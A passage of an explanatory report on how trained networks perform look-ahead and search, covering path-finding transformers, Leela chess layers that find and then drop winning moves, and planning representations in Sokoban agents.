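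### Climbing a tree from the goal

Search is hard to detect in chess because nobody knows what Leela's procedure should look like. In a path-finding puzzle, the network has to find a route between two nodes in a *graph*, a set of points (nodes) connected by links. Researchers know every correct answer to such a puzzle and can set the number of steps it takes to find it.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a network trained to find paths through trees, which are graphs that branch out from a root and end in leaves. Each input lists the links of a 16-node tree, then the leaf that is the goal, then the root. The network has to write out the path from root to goal, one node at a time. It has six layers with one attention head each and about 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000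 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The network solves such a puzzle by starting at the goal and climbing to the root. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that this direction is easier because a node can have several children but only one parent, so the way up involves no choices. Someone solving the puzzle by hand might instead start at the root, try a branch, and go back if it led nowhere.

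For example, a tree might have the links 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6, with 1 as the root and 6 as the goal. The network has to find the step that follows 1.

- In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each link to the position that holds its end. The position for 6 now also contains the information that 5 leads there. The head also copies the goal, 6, to the last position in the input, where the network will make its prediction.
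- In layer 2, the head at that last position looks for the link that ends in 6 and copies its start, 5.
- Layer 3 does the same for 5 and finds 3.
- Layer 4 does the same for 3 and finds 1, which is where the path currently stands. The node just below it, 3, is the next step.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do the climbing *deduction heads* and the whole procedure *backward chaining*. The first layer prepares the links and each later layer climbs one level, so six layers can cover five links.

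For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once. It stores intermediate results at positions whose original content it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions *register tokens*. One register token might hold the chain from node B up to node A while the last position holds the chain from the goal up to B. A later layer copies the first chain to the last position and joins the two at B.

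If this also fails, the network falls back on a heuristic in its last two layers. Every link except those from the current node lowers the score of the node it leads to and raises the score of the node it starts from. These changes cancel out for most nodes in the middle of the tree. Scores fall for leaves that aren't children of the current node, and rise for children of the current node that have children of their own. The network therefore favours a next step that isn't a dead end, which is a sensible guess when the goal is far away.

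### Testing the account of the tree network

The researchers first tested whether a probe could read both ends of a link from the position of the link's end node. The probe's F1 score was 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. F1 combines the share of correct links found with the share of reported links that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

The main test was *causal scrubbing*, a stricter relative of patching. The hypothesis was that the head in layer 2 writes the node one link above the goal, the head in layer 3 writes the node two links above it, and so on, and that nothing else these heads contribute affects performance. If so, replacing a head's output with its output from a different tree should leave the network's performance unchanged, provided the relevant ancestor of the goal is the same in both trees. For paths of up to five links, the network kept close to 100% of its performance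 after these replacements. For longer paths, the first four layers still fitted the hypothesis but the last two did not, as one would expect if those two layers also merge chains and apply the heuristic.

Brinkmann and colleagues then patched the register tokens after layer 4 with activations from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four links, almost none on paths of five, and a large effect on longer paths. The registers therefore matter when a path is too long for simple climbing to finish within the model's layers. The heuristic also contributes to the predictions.

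This account is much more complete than any we have of Leela, but it describes a much smaller system. Every tree had 16 nodes, each node had one symbol for the start of a link and another for the end, and the analysis covers only inputs that list the links from the leaves upwards. Brinkmann and colleagues do not claim that large language models work this way.

The basic procedure is also not search in the sense used here. It is a clear case of look-ahead, because the network represents later steps of the path and uses them to choose the next one. But climbing from the goal produces only one chain, so there is nothing to compare. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) makes this point about trees in general, where at most one path connects any two nodes, so there is little need for genuine search. The registers come closer to search because they hold several partial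 paths, only some of which turn out to be useful.

### Searching from every node at once

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, removed the restriction to trees. The links in their graphs have a direction and never form a loop, but a node can have several parents, so a search can hit dead ends in both directions. The network has to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. The researchers measure difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps one has to explore to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

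What the network learned depended on its training graphs. Random graphs almost always need only one or two steps of lookahead, and a network trained on them did badly on graphs that needed five. The researchers therefore built a "balanced" set in which every lookahead appears equally often and simple shortcuts don't work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 nodes each, was almost perfect at every lookahead up to 20, the largest possible for graphs of that size.

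To find out how it did this, the researchers reconstructed its computation separately for each of 2,000 inputs. They set each attention link to either zero or a large value, and marked the link as important if the network's support for its original answer then fell far enough. They then altered parts of the input to see which nodes each important link depended on, and assembled the links into a diagram of what had moved where.

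The diagrams point to a procedure they call *exponential path-merging*. Each node's position stores the set of nodes that one can reach from it. At first the set contains only immediate neighbours. In each layer, a position copies the set stored at a node on the edge of its own set and adds it. If node 1 has a record that it leads to 3, and node 3 has a record that it leads to 5, then after the next layer node 1 has a record that it leads to 5. The distance covered can double with every layer, whereas the deduction heads in the tree network add one step per layer. (The procedure works equally well in reverse, with each position storing the nodes that lead to it.)

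Path-merging accounted for almost all the examples in the trained networks, and the same analysis did not find it in an untrained one. The researchers do not rule out that other procedures or heuristics operate alongside it. They also found that many merges were smaller than they could have been. The network had more layers than its training graphs required, so training did not require it to double the distance with each merge. This would explain why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

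In path-merging, the network works out where different continuations lead before it commits to one. It explores all of them simultaneously, unlike a chess engine that goes down one branch and backs out. Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves the word for procedures in which both the next step and the moment of stopping depend on the intermediate results. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass cannot do this for an unlimited number of steps. Path-merging does count as search under the definition used in this report, because the chosen step depends on a computed difference between continuations.

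Saparov and colleagues found that, with eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs fixed at 31 nodes, larger networks learned faster at first, but the amount of training needed to master the task showed no clear relation to network size. The team also trained networks to write down their steps as they explored. This needed only a few layers, but the networks still struggled as the graphs grew. The researchers say that much larger models, or training that starts with easy graphs, might do better.

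### How many steps fit into one forward pass

In principle, the number of reasoning steps a transformer can perform grows exponentially with its number of layers. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) puts the maximum for L layers between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, which is three or four steps for three layers and between 31 and 121 for six. A trained three-layer network reached the predicted maximum. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, for any k of at least 3, so eight layers are enough for 33 steps. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training on final answers will find them.

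Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how deep a search networks can learn through training. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central node. The network receives the links in random order, along with the end node of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. All branches look alike near the centre, so local clues don't reveal the answer. They trained each network on only one branch length, so it could not build up from easier cases, and gave it no credit for partial progress.

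An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch managed branches of three nodes and failed at four. Adding layers or attention heads did not change this. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, the largest models the researchers fine-tuned (trained further on the task), reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with worked examples, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. The threshold was lenient, because a model passed a given branch length if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

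Larger size mostly helped models handle more branches. Qwen 2.5-7B could pick the right one of ten branches at length three, where the small transformer failed, but like the small transformer, it failed on longer branches. Models failed on a 13-node graph with two branches of length six, but solved larger graphs with shorter branches.

The small transformer's attention patterns again suggest that it works backward from the goal. When it succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the links between the target and the centre, but when it failed, its attention was spread almost evenly over all branches. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports a similar backward procedure in networks trained on star graphs to predict more than one token at a time.

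Xu and colleagues explain the gap between their three steps and Saparov's twenty by distinguishing executing a procedure from discovering it. Each additional step repeats the same operation, so a network that sees short and long problems together can learn the operation on the short ones and extend it, whereas a network that sees only long problems gets no useful signal until it has the whole procedure right. Their results support this: models trained directly on lengths six to eight never did better than chance, while models trained on shorter branches stayed above chance at lengths of up to eight. When they tested these models beyond their training length, many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, which suggests that the models had traced the branch back from the target and run out of steps.

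Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, also found that training examples determine which method a transformer learns. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two nodes are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across. If most training graphs are within that size, the model learns the exact procedure. If most exceed it, the model learns a heuristic based on how many links each node has. Removing the oversized graphs from training made ordinary transformers learn the exact procedure as well.

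These limits apply to computation within one forward pass. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the path from target to centre, the models solved branches of length 20 after 20 training updates. Star graphs offer few wrong turns when starting from the target, which may be why writing helped more here than in Saparov's graphs. The researchers take these limits as some reassurance that models will have to put complex plans into writing, where people can monitor them. However, star graphs are an artificial task, and GPT-5.4's result of seven steps is a lower bound because nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune it.

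A network may also avoid step-by-step search altogether. In the tasks above, each graph is new and appears in the input. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead had transformers memorise one very large star-shaped graph, link by link, and trained them to give the path to some of its leaves. The networks then found the paths to other leaves without having been taught the intermediate steps. Learning to chain the memorised links this way should have been extremely hard. The researchers found that training had arranged the internal representations of the nodes so that those on the same branch lay close together, even if they had never appeared together in training. The network can then pick the right branch with a single comparison of distances. A task that seems to need many steps of search can thus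 become a lookup, as with the chess tablebase, though here the network built the table itself from separate links.

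## When look-ahead finds the right move and the network plays another

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela's policy network solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied some of its failures. In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, they showed that the right move often leads in the middle layers but loses its lead before the output. In the current version, they also test whether look-ahead supported that move and what displaces it.

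### Reading a move from every layer

The network normally gives move probabilities only after its last layer. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the *logit lens*, a technique from research on language models, to get them earlier. Each layer adds its results to the activations it receives, so activations in the middle of the network are already in roughly the format used by the final step, which scores the moves. A researcher can therefore skip the remaining layers and pass these activations straight to that step.

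The logit lens is harder to apply to Leela because the network rescales its activations after every addition, and the last step was trained on activations that had gone through all the rescalings. The researchers kept the later layers' learned rescaling factors and set everything else those layers contribute to zero, which required no training. A common refinement of the logit lens trains a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, but that would tend to erase the disagreements they wanted to study.

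The method yields 16 chess players, one for the raw input and one for each of the network's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. In a tournament, their ratings rose with every layer. The input alone reached 351, layers 6 to 11 stayed between about 1,000 and 1,120, layer 12 reached 1,356, layer 13 reached 1,670, and the full network reached 2,268. The steep climb begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the attention head that links the third move to the first.

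In single positions, the ranking of legal moves develops much less smoothly across layers. Until about layer 12 it has little to do with the final ranking, and the top move may change several times before the last layer.

### Solved in the middle, lost at the end

A *forgotten puzzle* is one in which the correct first move is the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched for these using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, which keep only positions where a weak network misses the first move and the opponent's reply is nearly forced. They also required the full network to give more than 50% to each later move the player has to find, so it would play the rest of the combination correctly if given the first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones under the same filters. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles,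 four other Leela networks also lost solutions that their middle layers had found.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check, and every other move loses. The network gives the capture a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the output. The top move in the output is a queen retreat to c8, which had less than 0.1% two layers earlier.

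The value head, the network's second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, favors the capture instead. When the researchers ran it on the positions that follow each legal move, it gave Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and at most 0.3% after any other move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it favored the position after the correct move.

This number is easy to over-read, because it comes from separate forward passes on boards where the move has already happened. At the puzzle position itself, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. In the example it gives 1.4%. Sandmann and colleagues explain this by how the value head learned. It predicts results under the network's own style of play, so its estimate for a position s should be close to an average over the moves m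 that the network might choose:

V(s) ≈ Σ_m π(m) · V(s after m)

Here π(m) is the probability the policy gives to move m. For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. These low estimates are appropriate because the network will probably miss the win. The 97.0% therefore shows that the network can recognise the won position one move later, but not that the first forward pass had established that the move wins.

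### The look-ahead tests come out positive again

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three kinds of test that Jenner and colleagues had run on solved puzzles: patching, cutting the link in L12H12 and probing for the third move. The correct move already has a low probability in forgotten puzzles, so they adapted the patching to accept an altered board if it lowered that move's log odds by at least 1. Excluding puzzles in which the squares of interest overlapped left 5,597 forgotten puzzles to patch.

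Again, patching the third move's target square did unusually large damage. The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if the effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles.

One entry in L12H12 links the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, as it had in solved ones. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting this entry did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the example, cutting it lowered the probability of the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was not going to play the capture anyway, but the probability it gave that move still depended on information about a later move.

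The probe correctly identified the third move's target square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Some of the gap may come from the puzzles, since a probe on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten set. The probe normally starts from the network's chosen first move, but that move is wrong in these puzzles, so the researchers supplied the correct one. The result therefore shows that the follow-up can be read from the network when the probe is given the right first move.

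### Was the middle layer right by luck?

Because the network has 15 layers and its top choice keeps changing, some layer will sometimes rank the right move first for a bad reason. In the example, the capture on f1 already leads after layer 0 with 46% of the probability, but the queen's four possible captures together have 98%. The layer favours queen captures, and one of them happens to be right, so this need not involve look-ahead. At layer 12, though, the capture on f1 rises from 60% to 88% while its main rival, a capture on h2, falls from 23% to 3%.

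To separate the two explanations, Sandmann and colleagues took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present by their standard and the correct move still led after layer 13. When they cut the L12H12 link and read the move off layer 13 again, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases. In the controls, cutting all the head's other entries displaced it in 9.8% of cases, and cutting only the strongest of them displaced it in 5.8%. The controls had some effect because the lead was often narrow, with a median probability of 0.39. A second head, L13H3, partly backs up L12H12. Cutting the link in both heads displaced the correct move in 44.4% of cases, against 7.5% for the matching control.

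Without the requirement that look-ahead be present, 3,781 puzzles had the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting both links displaced that move in 32.2% of them, compared with 8.4% for the control. That is about 1,200 puzzles, or a seventh of the forgotten set, and the control suggests that the move would have been displaced in some of these anyway. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because information about the third move can reach the first move's square by other routes. More than half of the forgotten puzzles fall outside this test because the correct move no longer ranked first after layer 13.

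Look-ahead produced the intermediate solution in a sizeable minority of cases, and luck or a bias toward captures may explain many of the rest. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof, and the evidence supports little more than that. Their broader claim, that look-ahead computes correct solutions that the last layers "systematically" override, fits some of the 8,648 puzzles much better than others.

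### A late turn towards safe moves

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, and they measured this with an old version of the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish 8, from 2016, scored positions with handwritten terms for things such as king safety and threats, which a person can read. For each term c and each layer ℓ, they computed how much the layer's preferred moves change the term on average:

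Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)]

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers tended to favour moves that threaten the opponent's pieces and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, the preference shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

A shift in averages doesn't show that the preference for safety causes the failures, so the researchers tested this by steering the network's activations. For each term, they computed the direction in the activations that would most increase the final output's preference for that term, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and added or subtracted it on all 64 squares. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, using a vector half as long as the layer's typical activations. It raised the share of the 10,000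 puzzles that the network solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the strength on one half of these puzzles and measured the result on the other, over 200 random splits.

On the full set, the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had missed and lost 129 it had solved. With the same setting, it also recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside this set, none of which had been used to choose the setting. Fifty random directions, tuned in the same way, helped much less.

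Puzzles nearly always reward aggression, so a push towards aggressive moves will raise the score whether or not the network had worked out the solution. Consistent with this, the same setting solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, nearly twice the rate. We would expect this gap if the network had already partly worked out the solutions to the forgotten puzzles, although the never-solved puzzles are probably also harder.

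The researchers tested a narrower concern, that each direction simply promotes captures, checks or sacrifices. Directions steered somewhat better when their terms were better at distinguishing these types of move, but the three strongest safety-related directions steered better than this relationship predicts.

Steering towards aggression at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13, though it lost 186 puzzles instead of 129. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered, the correct move's probability followed nearly its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the final layer. The steering seems to weaken whatever happens in the final layer more than it improves the earlier search for a move.

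How the network drops a winning move is still unknown. Sandmann and colleagues list this as a limit of their work. They also caution that they ran the causal tests on a single network, and that Stockfish's terms, which they apply only one move ahead, may not match the features Leela uses. They note that the perceptron in the last layer has a far larger output than those in earlier layers, so it may be involved. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced Leela's perceptrons and attention layers with sparse versions that are easier to interpret. Nobody has yet used this method to trace how the network drops a winning move.

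### The training target asks for the right move

Leela's policy network learned to reproduce the results of a search, so perhaps the search would also reject these sacrifices and the network has learned its lesson correctly. To check, the researchers ran the search on each puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data. At each step, it follows the move with the highest

Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + N(m))

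Q(m) is the average evaluation of the positions explored after move m, P(m) is the probability the policy network gives m, N(m) is the number of visits to m so far, and N is the total for all moves. The factor c grows slowly as the visits add up. A move with a small P(m) gets few visits at first, but if the positions after it look good, Q(m) rises and the move gets more visits. The share of visits each move receives is the training target for the policy network.

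On forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of them. Layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the right move, but they probably never came up. A preference for safe moves presumably helps in ordinary games, and the network also applies it in positions where it is wrong.

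The last layer also corrects more puzzles than it spoils. Of the 23,601 solved puzzles, about 5,500 had a wrong move ranked first after layer 13, while the last layer spoiled about 3,800 that layer 13 had right. The table shows the share of puzzles in which the complete engine plays the correct first move, by the number of positions it may search. It compares the engine using its normal policy with the engine using move probabilities read from layer 13.

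| Puzzles and source of the policy | 1 position | 8 | 32 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, last layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten, layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 99.3% |
| Solved, last layer | 100% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 100% |
| Solved, layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | >99.9% |

A modest search repairs most of the damage, because it evaluates the board after the sacrifice, where the value head is usually right.

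### Mechanism and behaviour

In the forgotten puzzles where look-ahead matters, the network represents the follow-up, and the probability of the right move depends on that representation. This meets most of researchers' criteria for a look-ahead mechanism, yet the network plays a different move. Predicting Leela's move from the link through L12H12 would give the wrong answer, but it would also be wrong to conclude from the queen's retreat to c8 that the network did not represent the mate. Patching and ablation measure whether information influences the output, but the move played also depends on everything else that affects the same scores, including preferences that may be unrelated to the line in question.

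Language models can also have gaps between what they represent internally and what they output. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) reports that false worked examples in a prompt can override a correct internal answer at a critical layer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained to play a board game, in which researchers swapped in activations from a similar board with a different best move. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model switched to that other move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the swap. Swaps at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Pushing the activations along a middle-layer direction that tracks turns in the game also left the output intact, although random pushes of the same size disrupted it. The middle layers of this model hold information that its choice of move does not depend on, just as some models encode a rhyme without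 using it.

Late layers can also correct a model's errors. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) reports that weakening the late layers of the language model Qwen-7B exposed errors mainly on questions where its middle layers had been wrong, a result that held only partly for Llama-8B. Any such reading of the middle layers depends on the decoder. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of language models that fail to give answers that can be decoded from their activations, replaced a conclusion from an earlier version because it had rested on a distorted readout. For Leela, treating the later layers' constant terms differently changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the forgotten set nearly unchanged.

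Sandmann and colleagues expect similar overrides in models that run without a search program to correct them. They extend the argument to language models trained to reason in text, where training strengthens sampled solutions that reach the right answer. If a strong preference keeps a model from ever sampling the right solution, training cannot strengthen that solution. They present no experiment on such models, and whether this happens in mathematical reasoning, for example, is an open question.

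## Plans in Sokoban agents: from behaviour to internal evidence

Leela's policy network carries nothing over from one move to the next. The best-studied Sokoban agents have a memory that lasts for the whole level, so researchers can check whether a plan forms there and whether it changes. Researchers first inferred from the agents' behaviour that they plan, and found evidence inside the networks several years later.

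### A puzzle with irreversible moves

The levels in these studies have a playing area of 8 × 8 squares with walls, four boxes and four targets. At each step the player moves up, down, left or right. A player who moves onto a box's square pushes the box one square further. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. A box in a corner can never leave it, so if the corner is not a target, the player has lost. Players can also lose in less obvious ways. To push a box left, for example, the player must stand on the square to its right, and another box may by then block the only path to that square.

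Sokoban is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that solves every Sokoban level in a reasonable time as levels grow. PSPACE-completeness concerns levels of unlimited size, so it does not prove that an 8 × 8 level requires search.

During training, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns 10 for completing the level. It also loses a fraction of a point at every step, and the level ends after about 120 steps. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, released the levels that most of this research uses. The "medium" levels are those that a small trained agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and the "hard" levels were filtered using a stronger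 agent.

### A memory laid out like the board

Guez and colleagues at DeepMind also introduced the agent, the *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC). An LSTM is a network with a memory, called the cell state, and learned gates that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. In the convolutional version, the memory is a grid with the same height and width as the board and 32 numbers on each square. A layer updates each square's numbers from the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

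The DRC stacks several such layers and runs the whole stack several times before each action. Let s stand for the memory of all the layers, i_t for the board at step t after some initial processing, and f for one run through the stack. With three runs, or *ticks*, per step, the memory after step t is

s_t = f(i_t, f(i_t, f(i_t, s_{t−1})))

The next step starts from this memory. Most researchers study DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three ticks, so it makes nine layer updates per step. A final block then turns the memory into move probabilities and an estimate of future reward. The whole network has about 1.3 million weights.

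Most information travels only between neighbouring squares, so it takes several updates to cross the board. The exception is that each layer also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board. The agent learns by trial and error, as training raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than the agent had estimated.

### Planning judged by behaviour

Guez and colleagues objected to definitions of planning that require an explicit model, because these describe the mechanism and ignore its effect, foresight. They asked how to describe a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They treated planning as a property of behaviour, with three signs: the agent copes with new situations, learns from little data, and does better with more time to compute.

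After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the levels in the easiest test set. A large network without memory solved 96%, and three networks structured to imitate planning algorithms solved 84%, 57% and 56%. The DRC also worked on levels with more boxes than its training levels had. Its success rate fell by 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven, compared with 34% for an earlier planning-based design.

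To test learning from little data, the researchers trained agents on only 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one tick, so the larger network had memorised less.

For the third sign, the researchers made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same during these steps, but the agents' memory kept updating. The forced waits, which later researchers call *thinking steps*, raised the share of medium levels solved by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM, whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve.

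### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle back to where it had started without touching a box. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, so these circles lowered its score. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was pacing to gain computation time, and that training had favoured the habit because losing a level lowers the score far more than a few extra steps do.

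They collected 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when the agent has done the least computation and a bad push can still make the level unsolvable. But an agent might also wander early because it has not yet settled on what to do, so they tested their explanation in three other ways.

The researchers first made the agent wait for six steps at the start of each level. About 75% of the early cycles disappeared, as one would expect if the wait had already given the agent the time it otherwise gained by cycling.

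Next, whenever the agent was about to walk a cycle of N steps, they held it still for N steps instead and then let it continue. In at least 60% of levels, it followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, 30 being the median solution length in the training levels. So in most cases, the cycle mattered because of how long it lasted, not where the agent went.

Finally, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with a "stay put" action that carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.09, while the penalty for moving remained 0.1. The number of steps spent cycling or waiting hardly changed, but waiting replaced many of the cycles. This supports the idea that the agent had been using the cycles as pauses. This test is the hardest to interpret, because the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%, a noticeable loss, though they call the two rates similar.

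The tests are good evidence that pacing gives the agent extra computation and that training encourages pacing, but they do not show that the agent represents a need for more time. A probe trained to detect from the activations whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for always answering "yes". The researchers concluded that the network probably does not represent that it is pacing.

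### Rules that could produce the same behaviour

These behavioural results rule out a lookup table like the one for chess endings, because such a table would fail on new levels and gain nothing from waiting. The agent could still be using learned rules that take several ticks to apply.

Suppose the network learned only to mark the squares from which a box could still reach a target. It might start by marking the targets, then extend the marks at each update to neighbouring squares from which a push is possible. More ticks would let the marks spread further, so the agent would avoid more fatal pushes if it waited. The rule applies to squares, so it would work for seven boxes as well as four. It would need few training levels because the DRC uses the same weights on every square. Training could also teach the agent to pace while the map was incomplete. But the network would have no plan, because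 it would never represent which box it was going to push where.

Such a rule would probably not solve 99% of levels by itself, because boxes also block one another. But a network could combine it with many other rules, and there is no obvious limit to how well they might work together. Bush and colleagues therefore trained another DRC(3,3), which solved 97.3% of new levels from the easiest set, and looked for a plan in the network's memory.

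### What each square reveals about the future

They had to guess how a plan might look in the network. In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends only on the squares around it, and the DRC's memory has a place for each square. They therefore looked for two facts about each square:

- *agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so, from which direction it will come the next time;
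- *box push direction*: whether a box will leave the square again, and if so, in which direction the agent will push the next one.

Both depend on what the agent later does, so researchers can determine the correct labels only after the level has ended. They also change as the agent moves, because they refer to the next visit or push.

Bush and colleagues trained the 160-weight probes described earlier separately for each layer and tested them on 1,000 new levels. The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. To avoid rewarding this, they calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers and reported the average, or *macro F1*.

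Averaged this way, the scores are between 0.87 and 0.93 for box push direction and between 0.80 and 0.86 for agent approach direction, depending on the layer. A probe given only the raw contents of the same square scores about 0.25 and 0.23. That baseline is very weak because an empty square alone doesn't show where a box will go. When Bush and colleagues gave the probes a 3 × 3 block of squares instead, the baseline scores doubled to about 0.52 and 0.46, still far below those from the agent's memory. The scores from the agent's memory rose by at most about 0.08, which suggests that the network stores most of the information about each square at the corresponding position in its memory.

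Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained the probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. Each probe had 10,240 weights, but they did only somewhat better than probes trained on the raw board. The agent's plan therefore resembles a map with arrows on it more than a list of moves, and such a map does not show which route the agent will take first.

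Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same map in their own agent and tested it on hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, excluding the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, most joined up into routes from particular boxes to particular targets. Some routes had gaps or wrong turns. Mistakes were more common in the agent's path than in the box routes, and the researchers suspect that the network first plans where the boxes should go and then adds the agent's walking in between.

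The map meets the first of the three conditions for planning, that the agent forms plans. Probes alone cannot show that the agent uses the map.

### Plans that improve with computation

If the network builds the map gradually, the map should get better while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and decoded both kinds of arrow after each tick. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers.

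The score compares the decoded arrows with what the agent later does, so it measures how settled the plan is, not how good it is. An agent that stuck to a terrible plan would score well. To connect the changing map with better play, one has to look at which levels the agent starts to solve. Taufeeque and colleagues took levels that the agent solved only after six thinking steps and compared its play with and without those steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which suggests that it took an easy point and blocked the rest of the level.

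They also measured the map during pacing, pairing each step in a cycle with a step at the same time in another level where the agent was not in a cycle. On hard levels, F1 averaged 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the matched steps, so the agent tended to pace when its plan was poor. During cycles, F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37. The two distributions overlap, and the researchers conclude that some cycles are accidental.

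The team also trained a ResNet, a network without memory that computes everything anew at each step. A probe on all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, almost as high as for the DRC. As expected, the ResNet's plan did not improve from step to step, but it did improve from layer to layer within a single step, at least in the early and middle layers. A network can therefore represent long routes without memory, but the DRC's design also lets it continue working on them across steps.

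The plan also seems to be largely complete before the network's final block. That block accepts only boards of the standard size, so Taufeeque and colleagues removed it and chose each action from probes on the board-shaped memory. The altered agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were longer and wider than any in its training, including one that was 13 × 17. One level took 128 thinking steps. On levels with a long zigzag route, the agent succeeded up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 however long it waited, so extra time does not remove the limit on the length of route it can handle.

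### Steering the agent onto the longer route

To test whether the plan influences the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues ran the steering experiment mentioned earlier in levels with a short and a long route. In one type of level, the agent can walk either route to the area with the boxes. In the other, three boxes stand next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along either route. They designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each, so there are fewer distinct situations than levels.

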